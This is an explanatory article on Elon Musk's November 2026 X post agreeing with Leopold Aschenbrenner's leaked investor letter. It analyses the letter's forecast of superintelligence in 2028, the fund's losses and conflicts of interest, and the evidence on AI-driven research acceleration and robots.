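# Elon Musk's X post on Leopold Aschenbrenner's superintelligence forecast, November 2026

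## Aschenbrenner, his fund and the leaked letter

In late November 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that "Leopold is right" and that superintelligence and robots will far surpass all human activities. He added that exact timing matters enormously for investment decisions. He was referring to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who now runs a hedge fund that bets on AI. A few days earlier, Aschenbrenner had sent the fund's investors a very long letter about what he expects AI to do to the world and to their money, and the letter had since leaked. Musk used only the first name, and *马斯克：Leopold说得对* (2026), a one-paragraph newsflash from 新浪财经 about the post, included a note telling Chinese readers who Leopold was.

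Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all intellectual work. It is a stronger idea than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Aschenbrenner gives separate dates for the two, with AGI first. The definition of superintelligence covers only intellectual work, and a superintelligent AI would still need a physical means of constructing a building. Predictions about robots are therefore a separate claim, and Musk and Aschenbrenner make both.

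### From Columbia to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner is about 25. The fullest account of his career is a Fortune profile based on conversations with more than a dozen friends, former colleagues and acquaintances. He declined to comment for it. The German-born son of two doctors, he entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 at the top of his class. While there, he helped found the local chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good and has put a lot of both into AI safety. Through that network he got a job at the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that the charity had been giving away money stolen from customers. Fortune reports no evidence that anyone who worked at the charity knew.

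In 2023 Aschenbrenner took his first job at an AI lab, on OpenAI's new "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to steer AI systems far smarter than any human. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. That may stop working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, and nobody knew what to use instead.

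OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Two months later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, and that this was normal at the company. He thinks the real reason was an earlier memo in which he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagrees with much of what he has since said about the company. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, and it hardly matters for the purposes of Musk's post. It matters more that Aschenbrenner spent only about a year inside a leading lab and left two and a half years before he wrote the letter, so what he knows about the labs' current work comes from public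 sources and the people around him.

### The 2024 essay and the fund

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay online, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. The title refers to a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, who he believed could see what was coming. AI safety researchers normally use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which they regard as a risk. His main forecast was AGI by 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the decade. He extrapolated from the fairly steady rate at which AI systems had become more capable as developers gave them more data and computing power, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, told Fortune that Aschenbrenner stood out for his willingness to "really bet on the exponential".

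An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken the common wisdom of the leading labs and packaged it well. His view of AGI was less common outside those labs. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024), a summary from the month of publication, described it as a minority view in the industry. It has since become more common. In *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the blogger Varun (2026) treats him as a stand-in for the small group of true believers who steer much of the technology's development.

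The essay has held up well so far. Varun quotes Stephen Witt, who revisited it for The New Yorker and listed four predictions: that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that traditional software firms would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Witt concluded that all of this has happened. Revenue has grown a little more slowly than the essay suggested. Aschenbrenner had sketched a path on which a leading technology company would reach $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026, but Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October, according to a figure from his own letter relayed by the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

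Aschenbrenner announced a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, alongside the essay. Its first backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who invest in AI together, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. He hired Carl Shulman, who had spent years forecasting AI and thinking about how to govern it, as director of research. The fund's strategy was to buy shares that should gain from AI (chipmakers, data-centre builders, power companies) and to bet against industries that AI might leave behind. When an investor asked why he had not set up a venture capital firm to back AI start-ups, he replied that AGI would affect the whole economy so much that only the most liquid markets could fully capture it.

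By March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, his largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker, and the portfolio looked like a bet that electricity and computing power would be scarce in the AI boom. (US funds have to disclose only part of what they own.) Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, dates the fund's actual launch to November 2024, with just over $100 million. It had passed $4 billion by the start of 2026 and then grew roughly tenfold by June, before a crash in July nearly destroyed it.

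### The letter

The letter, dated 24 November 2026, is the fund's report to its investors for the third quarter of 2026. It is the fifth such letter and is 167 pages long.

News of the letter came in two steps. On 25 November Anissa Gardizy and Peter Rudegeair of The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the quarter, though it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Trade publications also covered the loss, including Hedgeweek in *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Then a stock analyst posted the full text online, as Truman Dickerson reported for Business Insider. According to Faisal, it circulated among investors from Friday 27 November and spread widely over the weekend, after a summary went viral on X. The Journal's story was about the loss, but the full text let people argue about the forecasts, which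 Musk was agreeing with.

Aschenbrenner predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. Along the way, he expects most of today's large companies to lose most of their value, including about 400 of the S&P 500, the main index of big American firms. He adds that robots could be mining asteroids for gold by the early 2030s, which would make the price of gold collapse.

The letter's prediction about asteroids got a lot of attention, but not everyone relayed it accurately. Aschenbrenner wrote that gold will become plentiful if faster technological progress lets us "mine the asteroids in the early 2030s". Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, quotes the full sentence, taken from The Independent. A list of predictions by a Chinese financial newswire, 财联社's *“AI神童”抛出五大惊人预测* (2026), omits the condition and states that space gold will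 flood the market. Another Chinese article, 东方财富网's *前 OpenAI 研究员阿申布伦纳预警“人工超级智能”* (2026), also relies on The Independent but puts commercial asteroid mining at the end of the 2020s, earlier than the date in the sentence Landymore quotes.

The Journal quoted from the letter before it was public, and Business Insider reported on the full text. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a long article for Tencent's technology desk, follows the letter's argument and charts so closely that its author very probably had a copy too. The Phoenix article is about as detailed, though it relies on outside analysts for its criticisms.

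Most of the other reports were second-hand. Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*, an article for The Next Web, credits the Journal, Business Insider and the Israeli site CTech, and notes that The Next Web had not reviewed the letter itself. *少年AI股神丨對沖基金SA第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, from Hong Kong's 信報, relays the Journal's report. The Ukrainian and Russian reports were further removed from the letter. InternetUA's *Маск заявив, що штучний інтелект і роботи перевершать людей* (2026) reprints an item from the news site NV, which had used Business Insider and Fortune. *Маск* (2026), from the Siberian news agency СИА, takes its account from the Russian business outlet RBC, which had also used Business Insider.

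According to 凤凰网, the website FourWeekMBA compared the letter with company filings and found two incorrect figures. Aschenbrenner writes that Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash, but the company's filing shows $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. He also writes that the chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed a small computing company, Sharon AI, at least $4.9 billion in revenue. Sharon AI's documents give the amount as *up to* $4.88 billion, depending on delivery and on how long the equipment runs. Neither error affects the superintelligence forecast, but both make companies in which the fund has invested look stronger.

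### Ties to Anthropic

Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Varun says she is the only person who reports directly to Amodei. Balwit and Aschenbrenner worked together at the FTX Future Fund. According to 财联社, their wedding was under way in July while Aschenbrenner's own fund was close to collapse.

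Anthropic was also the fund's largest private holding before it went public. The fund first invested early in 2025, and 凤凰网 puts the gain since then at about 14.8 times. 信報 reports that after the listing about 70% of the fund's portfolio was in listed companies and 30% in unlisted ones, the reverse of the split in August. The listing may not explain the whole shift, since Aschenbrenner was rebuilding the portfolio in the same months, but the stake is clearly very large.

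In the letter, Aschenbrenner tells his investors that Anthropic could be, by some measures, the most profitable company in the world by the end of 2027. He also argues that AI is speeding up its own development, and several of the figures he cites, as 晓静 relates them, describe work inside Anthropic. His forecast for the company, which employs his wife and in which he holds a big stake, therefore rests partly on its own numbers. Axios had already warned readers in 2024 that, as an AI investor, he was not a disinterested party.

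Aschenbrenner's friends count this in his favour. Douglas, who himself works at Anthropic, defended him in Fortune for backing his views with his own money, and a spokesperson for the fund said that nearly all of his net worth is in it. That is decent evidence that he believes what he writes, but much weaker evidence that he is right.

### Musk's companies

Musk has interests here too. He heads the electric-car maker Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots, and the rocket company SpaceX, which since February 2026 has included xAI, the developer of the Grok models and a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic. So if AI and robots come to outdo people at everything, he hopes to be selling both. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner estimates in the letter that SpaceX raised the price by about 60% in October.

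However, according to 凤凰网, the letter includes Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, along with Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, among the well-known companies that Aschenbrenner thinks could lose most of their value once superintelligence arrives.

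## What Musk wrote, and when

Musk commented on the fund twice on Saturday 28 November 2026, US time. He first joked at its expense. A few hours later, in the post that made the news, he agreed with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence and robots but added his caveat about timing. The wording of both posts comes from reports in Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian, which agree on the gist but differ in ways that affect the caveat's meaning.

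### The joke and the agreement

The order of the posts rests on Phoenix, which describes both. In the earlier one, Musk suggested that Situational Awareness change its name to make clear that it lacked any. He added that it would be a pity to let hubris go to waste, and that he should know. (This is probably a play on "A mind is a terrible thing to waste", an old American advertising slogan for a college fund.)

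Three days before the joke, The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had lost 65%. Musk was presumably laughing at a fund that had predicted superintelligence but not its own July results. He accused himself of hubris too, and the joke is not evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

Phoenix reports that Musk's tone had softened when he posted again. He now wrote that Leopold was right, that superintelligence and robots would far surpass all human activities, and that exact timing matters enormously for investment decisions. In the fullest version, from 新浪财经, he also described the growth that makes timing so important as exponential, but with extreme swings like those of a sine wave.

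None of the reported versions of the post gives a date for superintelligence or mentions gold, Anthropic or the letter. Reporters made the connection to the letter. InternetUA, relaying Business Insider, describes the post as a comment on the leak, and СИА calls it a reaction to the leak. They are very likely right, since Musk named Aschenbrenner while the letter was spreading across X. But neither Phoenix nor InternetUA reports whether he was replying to another post, which would help clarify what he meant. "Timing matters" would look like a comment on Aschenbrenner's predictions if it appeared under a list of them, but like a comment on the trades if it appeared under a post about the fund's losses.

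### Why the post has three dates

Different reports suggest that Musk posted his agreement on 28, 29 or 30 November. The discrepancy comes from time zones and slow reporting.

新浪财经 published its newsflash at 10:23 on Sunday 29 November in Beijing, which was 21:23 on Saturday in New York and 02:23 on Sunday in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Musk must have posted before then. Phoenix dates the joke to 29 November Beijing time, a day that began at 11:00 on Saturday in New York. Both posts therefore went up within less than ten and a half hours, while it was Saturday 28 November throughout the United States. If "a few hours" separated them, the agreeing post went up between early Saturday afternoon and 21:23, New York time.

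The end of that period is more certain than the beginning, because the post must predate 新浪财经's report and a newswire's time stamp is hard to get wrong. The beginning depends on one date in an article that Phoenix published a day later. Even if that date is wrong, the agreeing post is unlikely to be much older, because the leaked letter only spread widely that weekend.

Most of the Russian coverage came on Monday, 30 November. The state-owned news site Vesti published Мария Фещук's article, *Илон Маск оценил перспективы развития ИИ и робототехники* (2026), at 07:56 Moscow time. The news site Life.ru (2026) followed with *Люди уступят машинам* about an hour later, more than a day after Musk's post.

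| Report | Beijing | Moscow | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 新浪财经 | 29 Nov, 10:23 | 29 Nov, 05:23 | 28 Nov, 21:23 |
| Phoenix | 30 Nov, 11:17 | 30 Nov, 06:17 | 29 Nov, 22:17 |
| Vesti | 30 Nov, 12:56 | 30 Nov, 07:56 | 29 Nov, 23:56 |
| Life.ru | 30 Nov, 14:00 | 30 Nov, 09:00 | 30 Nov, 01:00 |

Musk wrote the post at least a day before Vesti's article by Moscow time, and two days before it by American time. Business Insider's report, which InternetUA dates to 29 November, came out in between. Vesti doesn't date the post, so a reader will naturally assume that Musk had just written it.

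### The sine wave

The phrase about the curve appears in both Chinese accounts. Sina Finance uses the literal term for a sine wave (正弦波), while Phoenix describes an exponential curve that oscillates violently. InternetUA and Vesti both print what look like complete quotations from Musk, but neither mentions a curve.

Musk almost certainly wrote something like the sine wave phrase, since a translator in a hurry may well drop an awkward phrase but is unlikely to invent one. Phoenix published a day after 新浪财经 and could have just tidied up the newsflash, but it also mentions the joke, which the newsflash doesn't, so it had at least one other source. The versions without the phrase may not be independent, as InternetUA's and СИА's accounts both go back to Business Insider. If someone shortened the quotation early on, everyone who relied on that version would have lost the same words.

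The phrase is odd, because sine waves and exponentials behave very differently. A sine wave goes up and down around a fixed level, and an exponential grows by the same percentage in every period. The simplest way to combine them is to let the logarithm of some quantity y rise steadily while it also swings:

ln y = gt + a sin(ωt)

Here t is time, g is the underlying growth rate, a is the size of the swings and ω sets how often they occur. The growth rate at time t is g + aω cos(ωt). If aω is smaller than g, that rate is always positive, so y speeds up and slows down but never falls. If aω is larger than g, y falls during part of every cycle but ends each cycle higher than it began.

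If something doubles every year on average and goes through one full swing around that trend each year, swings of only about 11% either side are enough to make it fall at times.

Musk surely didn't have an equation in mind, but the two cases suggest different subjects. AI progress may speed up and slow down, but it has hardly gone backwards. According to Phoenix, Aschenbrenner estimates in the letter that effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) has grown about tenfold a year for the past few years, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of about three.

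If Musk was describing violent swings, he probably meant the prices of AI shares. The fund bought the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix at about 180,000 won a share and held it as the price rose to 2.9 million. The shares then lost nearly two-thirds of that gain. The fund's holding in Kioxia, a Japanese memory-chip maker, fell by about 80%. Someone who bought SK Hynix when the fund did would still have about six times their money after the fall, while someone who bought at the top would have lost around 60%, even if both held the same view of AI.

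### Two claims and an ambiguous caveat

In the post where he agreed, Musk predicted what superintelligence and robots will eventually be able to do. He added a claim about investing as a qualification.

In the Ukrainian and Russian versions, Musk says Leopold is right that superintelligence and robots will far surpass human activities, so his agreement covers only that statement. 新浪财经 puts a comma after "Leopold is right" and then gives the prediction, which could be read as a broader endorsement. Phoenix's paraphrase has the narrower sense, which is safer to assume. Aschenbrenner listed companies that could lose most of their value, including Tesla and SpaceX, but Musk didn't endorse that list.

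The caveat is harder to interpret because "timing" is ambiguous. Musk could have meant that it matters enormously when an investor buys and sells, or that it matters enormously to an investor when superintelligence arrives.

If superintelligence arrives in 2028, exactly as Aschenbrenner predicts, the caveat still fully applies on the trading reading, because an investor who knew the date in advance could buy at the wrong moment and be wiped out in 2026. On the arrival reading, the caveat would then matter little, since Aschenbrenner would have been right about the date. If superintelligence instead arrives in 2040, the caveat would be a serious objection to the letter on the arrival reading, even if the fund had never had a bad quarter.

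The translations differ on which reading they support. 新浪财经 uses 时机, which means the right moment to act, and applies it to investment decisions, which favours the trading reading. The quotation in СИА's headline also ties the timing to the decisions. InternetUA's Ukrainian wording would fit either reading, and it relays a comment by Fortune that the post could be taken as doubt about Aschenbrenner's dates. Vesti includes both readings. It quotes Musk on the exact timing of investment decisions, but in her own summary Фещук writes that he drew attention to uncertainty about when the changes will come. The English word "timing" covers both senses, and a translator more or less has to pick one, so counting translations won't settle which one Musk meant.

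### What each reading would mean for Aschenbrenner

If Musk was talking about trading, he could agree with every forecast in the letter, including "full-on superintelligence in 2028", and object only to how Aschenbrenner ran the fund. Phoenix takes the caveat this way and attributes it to the 65% loss. This reading would also make the two posts consistent, since the joke was about a fund that failed to protect itself, and the later post would concede that its founder was still right about AI. Aschenbrenner might not disagree, because he acknowledges the loss in the letter.

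On the arrival reading, Musk agrees with much less of the letter. He would be endorsing the claim that superintelligence will arrive but withholding judgement on when, and much of the letter is about when. Aschenbrenner expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by November 2027. He expects automated AI researchers better than any human by the end of the year. He also writes, in a line that Landymore quotes, that "2027 might be the last year that feels vaguely normal". If Musk doubted these dates, the letter gives him some support, because Aschenbrenner notes that he assumed the curve behind the predictions about Claude and did not fit it to data.

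The investment case also depends on the schedule. According to Phoenix, Anthropic's valuation is about 9.3 times the revenue brokers' analysts expect it to earn in 2027, but less than twice the revenue Aschenbrenner expects. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI together will be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which would take roughly a sevenfold increase in about a year. If the same growth took five years, he could be right about superintelligence and still have overpaid for the shares.

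A weaker version of the arrival reading is that Musk had no particular objection to 2028 and was only pointing out that a lot depends on it. Even the stronger version leaves open whether he thought 2028 was too early or too late. He may have thought it was too late, though most people would assume the opposite. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an X post from late August in which he predicted that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027.

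Other people who disliked the forecasts were more direct. According to InternetUA, Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, objected that Aschenbrenner had taken too little account of how costly and difficult it would be to deploy robots quickly, which is a clear argument that they will come later than the letter suggests. Adam Majmudar, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the argument that AI will destroy companies' competitive advantages. Musk readily tells people they are wrong, and he could easily have written that the dates were off if he thought so.

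The trading reading is therefore more likely, mainly because of the sine wave and the fund's recent loss. But Musk may not have separated the two ideas. Someone deciding when to buy shares in AI companies will usually want to know when the technology is coming, and a short Saturday post could easily mix the two questions.

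## The claim that AI and robots will surpass all human activities

Whichever kind of timing Musk had in mind, he agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence and robots will far surpass all human activities. It is unclear what would show this claim to be false.

The claim could mean that AI will do intellectual work better than the best people, which is roughly the definition of superintelligence. It could mean that machines will also do physical work better, which requires good bodies too. Or it could mean that machines will replace people economically, so that customers and employers stop paying humans for work. Being better is neither necessary nor sufficient for economic replacement. Self-service tills are worse than a good cashier but have replaced many cashiers, while a robot that laid bricks better than a bricklayer but cost ten times the wage wouldn't replace any bricklayers.

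Musk may have meant that machines will do far more in total than humanity does, rather than that they will outdo people at each task, since strictly speaking one surpasses a person and not an activity. He made a similar comparison in July, when he told The Economist that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity in about five years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). But InternetUA and Vesti both translate the phrase as all *kinds* of human activity, which suggests a task-by-task comparison. The claim about totals is also much easier to satisfy, since machines could produce a thousand times as much as people do and still be very bad at some ordinary tasks, such as putting a coat on a toddler.

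The best guide to what Musk meant is an interview he gave in October to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on the podcast The Builders. In AGI 2050's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that AI and robots will outdo people at every single thing, in efficiency and in the quality of their decisions. He therefore seems to mean every task, though he expects people to go on planting and cooking because they enjoy it. He also points out that retired people seem happy enough without jobs.

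Musk uses the word "superintelligence" loosely, though. *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) quotes him as announcing on 22 November, six days before the post about Aschenbrenner, that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." If he had meant AI that beats the best people at essentially all intellectual work, it would be odd for him to use the future tense six days later. Perhaps he counts an AI as superintelligent once it beats everyone at something very hard.

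### Five hard cases

Musk's claim is easiest to support in mathematics, because a proof requires no physical work and anyone competent can check it, regardless of who wrote it. Aschenbrenner writes in the letter that AI has already solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. By his account, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents together solved one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), which lists fifty of his claims with a short counterpoint to each, rates this one as potentially the strongest piece of evidence in the letter.

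Plumbing knowledge isn't secret, and an AI can probably diagnose a leak in an old house from a photograph. The harder part is freeing a seized valve behind the bath, on a pipe that goes nobody knows where, without using so much force that the room below floods. A superintelligent AI without a robot could talk the owner through the repair, perhaps better than any plumber could by phone, but somebody would still have to do the work by hand. For Musk to be right, a robot has to do this better than a plumber. To put plumbers out of work, it also has to be cheaper per visit.

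In one shift, a nurse might notice that a patient's colour is off, work out a dose, turn a heavy person over without hurting them and sit with someone who is frightened. AI could get better than people at working out doses without having a body, but turning the patient takes a strong and very safe robot. Some frightened patients want another human being with them, and for them a robot that behaved in exactly the same way would not be the same thing. Nobody knows how many would still feel that way after a few years of excellent robots.

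IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's best players have no chance against a good program. People still play in tournaments and watch them. Chess programs don't compete with human players for their audience, and consulting one during a game is cheating. Musk's gardeners and cooks would be in much the same position.

The Mona Lisa is Aschenbrenner's own example. He calls it the best thing to own for the long term, because no AI can make a unique historical object obsolete. As 小小 (2026), in *巨亏65%后，25岁“AI股神”再放豪言*, explains his reasoning, the painting's value comes from its place in history and not from the cost or skill of making it. A robot could reproduce every brushstroke and the copy would be worth very little. This doesn't refute Musk, since painting is an activity and the Mona Lisa is an object. (As investment advice it has a drawback: the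 painting belongs to the French state, which can't legally sell it.)

Aschenbrenner contrasts the Mona Lisa with gold. Gold from an asteroid is identical to gold from a mine in Nevada, so if robots bring back enough of it, the price of all gold falls. He argues similarly that robots would make building cheap and that factories could move to deserts, the sea or even space, so cities and good locations would matter less. But a good location seems to have more in common with the Mona Lisa. Even if robots could build a perfect copy of a Paris apartment elsewhere, people might well go on paying for the one in Paris.

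The most defensible version of Musk's claim is that machines will eventually outperform people at any activity whose results can be judged without knowing who produced them. That is still an enormous claim, but it does not imply that nurses will lose their jobs or that gold will become worthless.

### How Aschenbrenner gets to 2028

Musk gave no argument in his post. Aschenbrenner's, as Phoenix and 小小 relate it, goes roughly like this:

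1. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year.
2. AI is now speeding up the research that produces better algorithms. Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by November 2027.
3. By the end of 2027 there will be automated AI researchers better than any human. That year alone will bring about three ordinary years of progress.
4. Robots will have their "ChatGPT moment" late in 2027.
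5. Full superintelligence arrives in 2028. A second loop may begin then too, in which AI designs chips, robots build factories and data centres, and the extra computing power makes the AI better still.

The tenfold figure in the first step comes from hardware and algorithms each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so together they give a tenfold increase in one year and a hundredfold increase in two. If either stopped improving, the two-year increase would be only tenfold.

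Most of the schedule depends on the second step, recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic writes there that "we are not there yet" and that it isn't inevitable. Aschenbrenner thinks an early form has begun. By his figures, AI agents at Anthropic did 0.2 hours of work for every hour a human researcher worked in February 2026, and 19 hours by the end of August. At OpenAI, the equivalent ratio rose from 0.7 in early May to 8.

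These are striking numbers, but they measure how much the agents work and not how much of the research they can do alone. For that he relies on the automation curve, which he concedes is a hypothesis and not a fit to data. 小小 reproduces the chart. It has an S-shaped (logistic) curve for full automation, and another for a less demanding level that had already reached 50% in October 2026. A logistic curve has the form

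share automated = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which the share reaches half and k sets how steeply it rises. Aschenbrenner's two dates are five months apart, which makes k about 0.59 a month. Working backwards, the same curve puts full automation in November 2026, when he wrote the letter, at about 1.6%.

So nearly all of the rise was still to come. The beginning of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so a few points near the bottom are little help in estimating how steep the middle will be. If the share really was 1.6% in November but the curve is half as steep as Aschenbrenner forecasts, Claude would automate half of Anthropic's research by January 2028 and 95% by November 2028, a year later than he expects. Presumably he took the steepness from the easier level of automation, which is a reasonable guess, but the tasks that people hand over last are usually the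 hardest to hand over.

### The evidence on AI research

The best outside check is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and got unusually deep access to Anthropic for the report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), discusses the main findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

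That is good support for the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, though it is less firm than it sounds. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative was open to more than one interpretation, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's word for the central estimate.

Aschenbrenner also reports that engineers at Anthropic now merge more than 45 times as much code per day as they did in 2024. If that increase goes with only the doubling of progress that METR gives, then writing code wasn't the main limit on research. Aschenbrenner concedes part of this, writing that the number of experiments hasn't kept up with the amount of code because experiments need scarce chips, and that human judgement about what to try may be another limit. 虎嗅网 adds that the corresponding figure for OpenAI is only 5.1 times and complains that he doesn't explain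 the difference.

His forecast for 2027 looks fairly modest next to METR's estimate. His median is three years of progress in one year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.2. That would require about 1.5 times the pace METR estimated for October, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. Ajeya Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculating that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and "naive" is her own word. Still, 2028 is not a fringe date among people who follow this closely.

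The step from three years of progress to superintelligence is shakier. On the index Aschenbrenner uses, which combines many benchmarks, three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and Claude Opus 5.5. Another jump of that size would be very impressive, but it may not be enough for AI to do essentially all intellectual work. Mathematics may be a misleading guide to other fields because an AI can practise on problems with checkable answers.

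As a rule of thumb, Aschenbrenner thinks AI's progress in mathematics runs six to nine months ahead of its progress in programming, which runs 12 to 18 months ahead of other white-collar work. Counted from the proofs of late 2026, the combined lag of 18 to 27 months would put other white-collar work at the same point between about mid-2028 and early 2029. That roughly agrees with his date, though it leaves little room for delay.

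The forecast depends on rapid automation at Anthropic and also assumes that nobody slows down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to go more slowly and has called for labs to coordinate on the pace of development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic notes that its figures would probably shift if they did.

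### The evidence on robots

Musk thinks most of the value will come from robots, the half of the claim with less evidence behind it. He told Isaacson that digital superintelligence alone might raise the world's output by 20–30%, or about $30 trillion a year, which he regards as useful but not a new kind of civilisation. Whales and dolphins have large brains, he said, but can't do much without hands. He thinks the economy could grow to a million times its present size with robots and expansion into space. His example is a mass driver on the Moon, an electromagnetic catapult for launching cargo.

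The most encouraging result for Aschenbrenner comes from RoboDojo, a benchmark that tests general-purpose robot control in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 29. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 65, although Anthropic had not trained it specially for such tasks. This suggests general intelligence carries over to controlling a body, which would make it more likely that robots arrive soon. But 虎嗅网 objects that getting from a simulated benchmark to the physical world takes a whole industry. A simulation includes faults such as seized valves only if a programmer anticipated them.

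Most robots that work at scale do one task. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, for example, unload boxes from trailers and shipping containers. They have unloaded more than 50 million and handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Machines have outperformed people at single physical tasks since the steam engine, but "all human activities" includes odd jobs that nobody would build a special machine for.

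Humanoid robots are the usual answer to that. WinFuture's *Autohersteller* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng plans to start mass-producing its humanoid, Iron, in January 2027 and expects to make more profit from robots than from cars before long. Mass production shows that a company expects buyers, but it doesn't show that the robot can fix a bath. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, was more cautious in August. International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) reports his view that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development moves slowly. He sells humanoids, so he has little reason to understate their prospects. But his estimate assumed slow development, and he gave it before Claude's score on RoboDojo.

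In Wang's slow scenario, versatile robots would arrive between 2031 and 2036, which would nearly rule out asteroid gold in the early 2030s. Even with good robots, the trip takes time. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe left for the asteroid Bennu in 2016, and its capsule returned to Earth in 2023 with about 120 grams of dust and rock. A superintelligent engineer could surely design a faster and much bigger mission, but for gold to flood the market by, say, 2032, the mining ships would have to leave very soon after superintelligence arrives.

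### Golub on deployment and Majmudar on companies

Ben Golub objects that Aschenbrenner underestimates how costly and difficult it would be to deploy robots quickly. This objection is about what happens after someone has built a good robot. Software can be copied almost for free, but each additional robot needs motors, batteries, a factory to build it and someone to repair it.

Some rough arithmetic shows the size of the problem. A robot that worked around the clock would put in about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so it would take something like a billion robots to match the world's three and a half billion or so workers. The car industry makes around 90 million vehicles a year. If every car factory switched to robots tomorrow and made one in place of each vehicle, a billion would take about eleven years. (Many of those workers sit at desks, so the real requirement is smaller,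 but the factories wouldn't all switch tomorrow either.)

Aschenbrenner's second loop partly answers this. If robots can build robot factories, production could grow faster than the car industry, and he expects the first robots to build data centres and chip plants, where they help most. If the number of robots doubled every six months, a million would become a billion in five years. But people have to build the first million in ordinary factories with ordinary suppliers, and Golub's objection is strongest there. It is a good reason to doubt that property or gold will collapse within a few years, but it doesn't weaken Musk's claim, which gives no date and is most likely about how well machines can do things rather than how many of them there are.

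Adam Majmudar objected to a different part of the letter, the argument about how companies lose their competitive advantages. Aschenbrenner values American non-financial companies at about $77 trillion, including about $28 trillion in physical assets and about $5 trillion in intellectual property on the books. He attributes the remaining $44 trillion, which appears on no balance sheet, mainly to employees' skills and further intellectual property. He argues that superintelligence would make both cheap. He cites Tom Brown of Anthropic, who said that Claude got the company's systems running on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers several months. If that becomes normal, customers have much less reason to stay with Nvidia.

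小小 objects that replacing a task is not the same as replacing a company. A company also has permits, physical networks, suppliers and customers who trust it, and a newcomer can't get those through intelligence alone. This seems right for an electricity grid but less convincing for a company that mainly sells software. The analysts that Phoenix quotes ask a more awkward question: if AI makes expertise so easy to copy, why wouldn't competitors soon catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI too? The investor Gavin Baker, who otherwise liked the letter, also worries about competition among the labs.

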